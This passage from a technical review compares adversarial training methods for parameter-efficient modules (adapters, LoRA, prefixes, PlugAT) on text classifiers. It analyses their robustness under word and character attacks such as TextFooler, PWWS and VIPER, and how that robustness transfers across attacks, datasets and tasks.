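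AdvTrain probably updated all the weights. Nguyen and Le don't say so outright, but their table of computing requirements represents it as a complete set of weights, unlike the adapter methods, and they list separate training settings for full fine-tuning.

Even so, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using adapters, because AdpMixup also trains them separately on clean and attacked texts and chooses a new mixture for every input. AdapterSoup, which always averages the two adapters equally, also beat AdvTrain on attacked texts, by 1.1 to 3.5 points. Training a single adapter on both kinds of text would test whether adapters themselves helped, but Nguyen and Le don't report doing this.

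AdpMixup lost its lead when compared with AMDA, a stronger whole-model baseline from Si and colleagues that blends clean and attacked examples. AMDA scored 90.2% on clean texts and 68.3% on texts altered by TextFooler, compared with 89.9% and 68.6% for AdpMixup. The other scores in that comparison match those for MRPC, so the result seems to cover only one dataset. All of these comparisons were static evaluations.

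### Large gains from a low start

Cohen and colleagues applied their one-step adversarial training to all of DeBERTa-v3's weights as well as to modules, using a small subset of Banking77. With full fine-tuning, adversarial training added 1.3 points on clean questions, 0.9 with words replaced, 0.5 with words deleted and 0.8 with words swapped, an average of 0.9. The average gain was 9.7 points for adapters, 12.8 for BitFit and 19.6 for LoRA.

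They suggest that adversarial training is more effective when it can change only a few parameters, and that a whole model is more likely to overfit the perturbed examples. But for full fine-tuning they report only the gains, not the accuracies, so the whole model may still be more accurate. For example, if LoRA classified 60% of clean questions correctly after normal training and the whole model 85%, the reported gains would bring them to 83.6% and 86.3%. LoRA did start from very low accuracies in the experiments with BERT and little data.

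The settings may also have favoured the modules. Cohen and colleagues chose the perturbation size in experiments that seem to have used LoRA, and they don't mention a separate search for full fine-tuning. The corruptions were also random rather than generated by an attack program.

### What theory predicts

Since full fine-tuning can reach any weights that LoRA can, perfect adversarial training of the whole model would do at least as well as LoRA on the training data. A module can still do better on new texts if full fine-tuning overfits, stops at a poor solution, or uses worse settings.

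*Look Within or Look Beyond?* claims to prove that PEFT is more sensitive to perturbations than full fine-tuning. When full fine-tuning reaches a minimum, the gradient is zero in every direction, so a small change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights alters the loss by only about $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^{\top}H\Delta\theta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Training a module makes the gradient zero only in the directions in which the module can move the weights. A change $\epsilon_\perp$ in any other direction therefore adds a term $\epsilon_\perp^{\top}\nabla_\theta L$, which is usually larger than the quadratic term when the change is small.

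This doesn't prove much about attacks on text. The added term can be negative, in which case the perturbation lowers the loss. And the theorem is about changes to the model's weights, whereas an attacker changes the words.

The paper's experiments on AdvGLUE, the fixed set of altered texts, used no adversarial training and gave mixed results. With RoBERTa-base, full fine-tuning averaged 36.6% over six tests, ahead of prefix-tuning at 34.7% and LoRA at 30.9%. On SST-2 alone, full fine-tuning scored lowest, at 34.6%, behind prefix-tuning at 43.9% and LoRA at 39.2%. With RoBERTa-large, the published averages were 55.4% for full fine-tuning and 55.3% for prefix-tuning, but the individual scores for full fine-tuning average only 53.8%. Neither the theorem nor these scores show which kind of adversarial training works better.

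### Why the prefix lost and PlugAT didn't

One likely reason is that the prefix had to learn the task as well as the defence, while PlugAT apparently started from a fully fine-tuned BERT. PlugAT's results suggest that adding a module to a fine-tuned model can improve robustness about as much as the baselines did by training the whole model. Nobody has tried the reverse, with PlugAT on a BERT that has not been fine-tuned and an adversarial prefix on a fine-tuned GPT-2.

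PlugAT is also larger relative to its model. It adds 40 positions, while the prefix adds 10. Its saved vectors amount to about 0.6% of BERT-base, compared with 0.14% of GPT2-medium for the prefix. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, shorter modules were less robust. The difference between an encoder and a left-to-right model may matter too, but neither paper tested both.

The third possibility is that PlugAT's baselines were weak. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared eleven defences for whole models under the same attack limits. They note that earlier researchers used embedding-space training mainly to improve clean accuracy, and they found that FreeLB's usual perturbations are too small for a good defence. Their variant, FreeLB++, takes more steps and searches a larger region. On AG News, it beat the previous best defence by 13.6 points under TextFooler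 and improved BERT's clean accuracy by 0.6 points.

In the same study, ordinary PGD training raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler attack on AG News only from 19.1% to 24.8%, while adding attacked texts to the training data raised it to 38.6%, so PGD can be a weak baseline. Zheng and colleagues don't give the number of steps or the bounds for their baselines. If they used PlugAT's own bound of 0.1, it was below even FreeLB's original range. They also left out FreeLB++, which was published a year earlier.

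Larger perturbations might have helped PlugAT as well, so a fair comparison would tune the perturbation size for both methods. The whole model might still gain more, because in Yang and Liu's experiments ten steps of PGD helped the whole model much more than the prefix. But they used a different model and a different kind of module.

FreeLB++ isn't always so effective. When Raman and colleagues used it with RoBERTa-base, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 40.2% to 43.4% on SST-2 and from 42.9% to 46.9% on AG News. Adversarial training with a single step did slightly better, at 44.0% and 47.7%. They got much larger gains by combining single-step training with their fill-in-the-blank method, which also trains every weight:

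| RoBERTa-base under TextFooler | SST-2 | AG News | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 40.2 | 42.9 | 28.2 |
| FreeLB++ | 43.4 | 46.9 | 37.2 |
| InfoBERT | 43.6 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| Single-step adversarial training | 44.0 | 47.7 | 39.0 |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 46.9 | 51.5 | 42.9 |
| Fill-in-the-blank, single-step adversarial | 53.8 | 62.7 | 52.2 |

The combined method kept clean accuracy within a point of standard fine-tuning on all three datasets, and the training took about twice as much computation. The method is therefore a demanding but practical standard for a module to meet. Neither Nguyen and Le nor Cohen and colleagues compared their modules with it, although both teams published later.

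### How many attacked texts keep their label

In all these scores, a changed prediction counts as a mistake, even if the attack changed the meaning of the text. To check whether this had happened, Raman and colleagues showed 250 BoolQ examples to graduate students in machine learning. A third of the examples were originals, and the rest were texts that TextFooler had altered to fool the combined model in the last row of the table. The students answered 85% of the original questions correctly and 74% of the altered ones. Their average confidence fell from 90% to 75%, and they suspected tampering in 29% of the altered texts and 6% of the originals.

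These figures allow a rough estimate of how many labels changed. Suppose that a share $q$ of the successful attacks reversed the correct answer, and that the students read every text as accurately as the originals. On the reversed texts, they would agree with the old label only when they made a mistake, so

$$0.85(1-q)+0.15q=0.74,\qquad q\approx0.16.$$

If the attacks instead made some texts ambiguous, and the students guessed on those, about 31% of the altered texts would be affected. So between two-thirds and five-sixths of the altered texts would still have a clear, unchanged answer. The estimate is imprecise, because the 11-point drop has a standard error of about 5 points, assuming one judgement per text. It may also overstate the share of affected texts for film reviews, where Jin and colleagues' judges seldom changed the label.

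For a model with clean accuracy $c$ and accuracy $a$ under attack, the attack succeeds on a share $c-a$ of all the texts. If a share $q$ of those successes changed the true label, the corrected accuracy is

$$a+q(c-a).$$

With $q=0.16$, the figure for Raman and colleagues' combined model rises from 54.0% to about 58%. The same correction would shrink PlugAT's lead over PGD under TextFooler on SST-2 from 4.3 to 3.6 points. It would also shrink the whole GPT-2's lead over the prefix under PWWS from 17.9 to about 15 points.

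The correction leaves these rankings unchanged as long as $q$ is the same for both models. But an attacker usually has to change more words to fool a more robust model, so the attack is more likely to change the text's meaning. The usual scores may therefore understate the advantage of the better defence.

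## Whether robustness carries over to other attacks, datasets and tasks

An attacker may use a different program from the one the defender trained against, and a company may want to reuse a trained module on another dataset or task. Much of the measured robustness remains when the attack changes, although some of it may not be real. When one team moved a module between two sets of film reviews, the module kept about nine tenths of its robustness gain in one direction and a third in the other. Nobody seems to have published a test of a robust adapter or soft prompt on a new task.

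### Prefixes trained on one attack's texts

Besides perturbing word vectors, Yang and Liu trained prefixes for GPT2-medium by running an attack program on each batch of SST-2 sentences and adding the altered sentences to the training data. They used synonym swaps from PWWS for one prefix, look-alike characters from VIPER for another, and paraphrases from SCPN for a third.

| Training texts | Epochs | Clean | PWWS | VIPER | SCPN | TextBugger | Trigger |
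|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 100 | 92.48 | 16.64 | 1.92 | 31.58 | 8.84 | 5.05 |
| With PWWS | 20 | 87.15 | 48.11 | 42.12 | 48.11 | 47.01 | 10.43 |
| With PWWS | 50 | 86.82 | 55.08 | 35.04 | 44.65 | 49.37 | 3.13 |
| With PWWS | 100 | 91.21 | 56.62 | 23.01 | 38.55 | 45.14 | 7.91 |
| With VIPER | 20 | 82.59 | 38.93 | 53.32 | 50.85 | 37.51 | 10.49 |
| With VIPER | 50 | 90.06 | 36.02 | 63.64 | 45.47 | 30.97 | 21.03 |
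| With VIPER | 100 | 93.63 | 25.54 | 52.22 | 36.19 | 21.75 | 5.22 |
| With SCPN | 20 | 72.27 | 41.35 | 40.14 | 54.64 | 42.17 | 16.20 |
| With SCPN | 50 | 87.64 | 34.32 | 43.33 | 62.93 | 35.04 | 10.38 |
| With SCPN | 100 | 89.13 | 28.45 | 39.32 | 59.91 | 23.39 | 2.69 |

Robustness mostly carried over to attacks that make changes similar to those in the training texts. After 100 epochs, training on PWWS texts had added 40 points under PWWS and 36 under TextBugger, which in this version also substitutes words. It added only 7 points under SCPN and 3 under triggers. Training on VIPER texts added 50 points under VIPER but only 9 under PWWS.

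VIPER is an exception. Training on paraphrases, which contain no look-alike characters, raised accuracy under VIPER from 1.92% to 39.32%, more than training on PWWS texts did. If the standard prefix scored so low because it often produced a word that was neither label, training on any odd-looking text might correct this and bring accuracy close to 50%. All six VIPER scores from prefixes not trained on VIPER texts are below 50%.

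Training the prefix on PWWS texts for 100 epochs instead of 20 raised accuracy under PWWS from 48.11% to 56.62% but lowered accuracy under VIPER from 42.12% to 23.01%. Yang and Liu suggest that the prefix overfits to the attack it trains on, which fits these results. But when the prefix was trained on VIPER texts, accuracy under VIPER fell from 63.64% to 52.22% over the last 50 epochs, and overfitting to VIPER should have kept raising it. Clean accuracy rose over the same epochs, so the prefix may have improved on ordinary sentences at the expense of altered ones in general. The training set had only 6,920 sentences, and the prefix was trained on each of them 100 times.

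After 100 epochs on PWWS texts, a prefix was more accurate under PWWS than the whole GPT-2 that Yang and Liu had trained on perturbed word vectors (56.62% against 48.38%), and about level with it under TextBugger. But the prefix was about 10 points less accurate than the whole model under both VIPER and SCPN, and 2.4 points less accurate on clean text. Yang and Liu didn't train the whole model on PWWS texts, which might have put it ahead again. Because the attacks were slow to run, 100 epochs took between about three and twenty days, depending on the attack, compared with nearly 30 hours for a prefix trained on perturbed vectors.

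### From one attack program to another

Nguyen and Le tried many more combinations of attacks with AdpMixup, which mixes a clean and an adversarial adapter for each text. They trained the adversarial adapter on texts from one attack program and tested the mixture on texts from another. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on attacked texts, averaged over five datasets and all the combinations.

| Test texts | No defence | Adapter trained on the same attack | Adapter trained on another attack of that kind | Adapter trained on the other kind |
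|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word attacks | 49.7 | 71.4 | 65.7 | 62.1 |
| Character attacks | 59.3 | 76.6 | 69.7 | 65.3 |

Against word attacks, an adapter trained on a different word attack kept about 74% of the gain, and one trained on character edits kept 57%. Against character attacks, an adapter trained on a different character attack kept 60%, and one trained on word attacks kept 35%. Training on character edits therefore helped more against word attacks than the reverse, as Nguyen and Le also note. This may be because a character edit often breaks a word into fragments that carry little meaning, so the adapter has to learn to rely on the other words, which also helps when an attacker replaces a word with a misleading synonym. Training on synonym swaps rarely exposes the adapter to broken words.

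BERT is an exception to this ordering. Its adapters trained on character edits averaged 63.5% against word attacks, while those trained on other word attacks averaged 60.3%.

### Shortcuts that also carry over

These tests were also static, so any shortcuts that raised scores against known attacks could have raised them against new attacks too. The detailed scores suggest this happened on at least two datasets.

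On MRPC, Nguyen and Le's scores are further evidence that RoBERTa models trained only on attacked texts gave every pair the same answer. Three models, trained separately on texts from TextFooler, BAE and PS (another word attack), all scored 63.2% on the PS pairs and 70.0% on the DeepWordBug pairs. Attacks can't change the answer of a model that always gives the same one, because its answer doesn't depend on the text. With TextFooler as its known attack, AdpMixup scored 64.2% on the PS pairs, only one point more than those three models.

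On SST-2, the BERT trained only on PWWS texts scored between 66% and 75% on texts from TextFooler, BAE, DeepWordBug and TextBugger, none of which it had trained on. But it also got most clean sentences wrong, so it may have learned to reverse the obvious reading, which would work against all of these attacks.

AdpMixup could also benefit from reversing the undefended model's answers. The undefended BERT scored 27.7% on SST-2 texts altered by BAE, so always giving the opposite answer would score 72.3%. AdpMixup, whose adversarial training examples came only from PWWS, scored 71.6%. The similarity may be a coincidence, but the test can't rule out that AdpMixup relies on such reversals.

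### Knowing two or three attacks

A defender could also use several known attacks to prepare for an unknown one. Nguyen and Le tested this with the four word attacks, always leaving out the one used in the test. AdpMixup's accuracy with RoBERTa rose from 65.7% with one known attack to 68.0% with two and 69.1% with three. (Their discussion quotes 65.8%, 66.8% and 68.6%, but those figures belong to the model trained only on attacked texts.) With three known attacks, AdpMixup was within 2.3 points of its accuracy when the test attack itself was known. With BERT, most of the improvement came from adding the third attack, which raised accuracy from 60.8% to 63.5%.

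Clean accuracy hardly changed. The published average for RoBERTa with two known attacks is 89.6%, but the scores for individual datasets average 91.6%, the same as the average with one or three known attacks.

As the number of known attacks grew from one to three, the clean accuracy of AdapterSoup, the fixed average of adapters, fell from 90.6% to 76.4%, and its accuracy on attacked texts fell from 64.7% to 59.8%. If it gives every adapter an equal share, the clean adapter's share falls from a half to a quarter. In AdpMixup, the clean adapter's weight is the average of the mixing ratios, so it doesn't shrink just because there are more adapters. Choosing the ratio for each text therefore gives a small advantage with one attack and a large one with three.

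All four attacks replace words with similar ones, so the held-out attack was always fairly similar to those used in training. A harder test would be to train adapters on three word-substitution attacks and then evaluate them on attacks that alter characters or add a universal trigger.

### PlugAT between short and long film reviews

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a PlugAT module trained on SST-2's short sentences would protect a classifier of IMDB's long reviews, and vice versa. They fine-tuned BERT on the target dataset and attached the module from the other dataset unchanged. In their published comparison, this combination beat whole models trained with FreeLB and PGD by a wide margin, but those models had been trained only on the other dataset, while PlugAT's BERT had been fine-tuned on the target.

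The table adds the results for models trained on the target dataset, which make a fairer comparison. All figures are accuracy under TextFooler.

| Model | Tested on IMDB | Tested on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the other dataset, no defence | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| FreeLB on the other dataset | 22.5 | 4.5 |
| PGD on the other dataset | 20.0 | 5.4 |
| Fine-tuned on the target, no defence | 12.2 | 4.9 |
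| Fine-tuned on the target, module from the other dataset | 34.0 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuned on the target, module from the target | 36.1 | 20.8 |

The share of the gain that survives the move is

$$\frac{a_{\text{moved}}-a_{\text{none}}}{a_{\text{direct}}-a_{\text{none}}},$$

where $a_{\text{none}}$ is the accuracy under attack of the undefended target model, $a_{\text{moved}}$ its accuracy with the module from the other dataset, and $a_{\text{direct}}$ its accuracy with a module trained on the target. For the move from SST-2 to IMDB, this is $21.8/23.9$, or about 91%. For the move from IMDB to SST-2, it is $5.4/15.9$, or about 34%.

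With 1,000 attacked IMDB reviews, the 2.1-point gap between the moved module and the direct one could easily be due to chance, but the 10.5-point gap on SST-2 is too large for that. The moved module's 5.4-point gain on SST-2 is also about four times its standard error, so some robustness carried over in that direction too. The moved modules lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points on IMDB and 1.1 on SST-2.

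This is a practical advantage for a company with a finished classifier, since it could reuse an existing module and skip adversarial training on its own data. A fair comparison would include a whole model trained adversarially on one dataset and then fine-tuned normally on the other. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this, so their results don't show that modules transfer robustness better than whole models do.

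### Why the two directions differ

The same imbalance appears when whole models are transferred between datasets. On IMDB, the PGD model trained on SST-2 was 18.0 points more accurate under attack than an ordinary model trained on SST-2, compared with a gain of 22.3 points when both were trained on IMDB. On SST-2, the gain was only 2.2 points when both were trained on IMDB, compared with 11.6 when both were trained on SST-2. The imbalance is even larger with FreeLB. Since whole models show it too, the imbalance probably comes from the datasets rather than from the use of a module.

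Text length is one candidate, because Zheng and colleagues limit the perturbation of a text as a whole. Their two moves of 0.03 shift all the word vectors by a combined length of about 0.06 at most. Spread evenly over $n$ words, that moves each one by

$$\frac{0.06}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which is 0.014 for a 19-word sentence from SST-2 and 0.004 for a 215-word review from IMDB. A module trained on IMDB would then practise on changes to each word that are less than a third as large, which may be too mild for short sentences where a single word can decide the label. In practice the search can concentrate the change on a few words, so the difference may be smaller. TAVAT, which limits each token separately, would be a good check, but the transfer test left it out.

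Text length may also matter because PlugAT adds 40 positions, which is more than the 19 words in an average SST-2 sentence but fewer than the hundreds in an IMDB review. A module trained on IMDB reviews could therefore receive too much of the attention on SST-2 sentences.

SST-2 and IMDB also differ in the amount of training data. In the versions that Nguyen and Le used, SST-2 has 67,347 training texts with an average of 10 words, and IMDB has 22,500 with an average of 234. If Zheng and colleagues used similar versions, the SST-2 module had three times as many examples and updates per epoch, but the IMDB module was trained on more than seven times as many words. Training one module on 22,500 SST-2 texts and another on IMDB reviews cut to 20 words would help separate the effects of size and length.

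Zheng and colleagues suggest that some robustness carries over because the datasets are similar and because training may produce similar adversarial examples on both. Both datasets consist of English film reviews with the same two labels, so this is about the easiest transfer a module could be tested on.

### New domains without an attacker

Cohen and colleagues claim that SDBN, their adversarial training for small modules, also helps with domain shift, meaning a change in the style or subject of the texts. For Yelp and Amazon reviews, which would be their best-known pairing, they show only a plot and give no accuracies. The plot places sentences from both sites on a plane and draws ellipses around the Yelp sentences that also include some Amazon ones. It uses t-SNE, which keeps neighbours together but distorts distances, so the ellipses can't show how far the perturbations in training reached.

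They did measure two other shifts, both with LoRA:

- A multilingual BERT learned to classify sentiment from 270 sentences in Egyptian Arabic, and they tested it on other Arabic dialects.
- DeBERTa-v3-large learned natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, from 77 examples of fiction. They tested it on another genre and averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

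In both experiments, SDBN was more accurate than standard training and than NEFTune's random noise, on the original domain as well as the new one. Cohen and colleagues report these results only as graphs. Since accuracy also rose on the original domain, the module may simply have learned the task better from very few examples, as it seems to have done in their tests with corrupted words. If SDBN helped with the shift itself, the accuracy gap between the two domains would have to shrink. Neither experiment included attacks on the texts, so the results provide no evidence on whether resistance to word substitutions or misspellings survives a change of domain.

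### Moving a module to a new task

In all these experiments the task stays the same. The "robust transfer learning" in the title of Han and colleagues' paper refers to transfer from pretraining to each task, with new adapters trained on that task's own data.

The closest test is of a different kind of defence, a model called ATINTER that rewrites each text before it is classified (*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, 2023). ATINTER was trained to protect a BERT sentiment classifier on SST-2, then placed unchanged in front of a BERT that sorts AG News stories by topic. Average accuracy under attack rose from 18.2% to 30.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.1%. Undoing suspicious substitutions apparently helps with more than one task. But a rewriter outputs ordinary text that any classifier can use, while an adapter's weights or a soft prompt's vectors work only inside the model they were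 trained for.

Most of the modules could not be transferred to another task, even in principle. Yang and Liu's prefix and Nguyen and Le's adapters learn the task and the defence together, so a sentiment prefix attached to GPT-2 would still output "positive" or "negative" when the task was to classify news topics. PlugAT is the natural candidate for transfer, because the frozen classifier it attaches to has already been trained for its own task.

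Robustness may or may not carry over to a new task. If the module has learned to produce similar features for a word and its near neighbours, that should help with news topics as much as with film reviews. But it may have learned only to protect the features that carry sentiment. Some tasks also depend on differences that sentiment classification can ignore. "A man is asleep" implies "a person is asleep", but not the reverse, so a module that gives "man" and "person" similar features could make an inference model less accurate.

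An experiment to settle this could run as follows:

1. Fine-tune BERT normally on AG News, and train a PlugAT module adversarially on SST-2.
2. Attach the module to the AG News classifier without further training, and run TextFooler directly against the combination.
3. Attack three other versions in the same way: the classifier alone, the classifier with a module trained adversarially on AG News, and the classifier with a module trained on SST-2 without perturbations.
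4. Repeat with several random seeds, and calculate the share of the direct gain that survives.
5. Do the same with an inference dataset such as SNLI.

The module trained without perturbations is needed because 40 extra positions alone could change the attack's success. SNLI should come second because training a module directly on it may not easily improve robustness, as Yang and Liu's results with PWWS suggest. Without that improvement, there is no gain to compare with the transferred module's.
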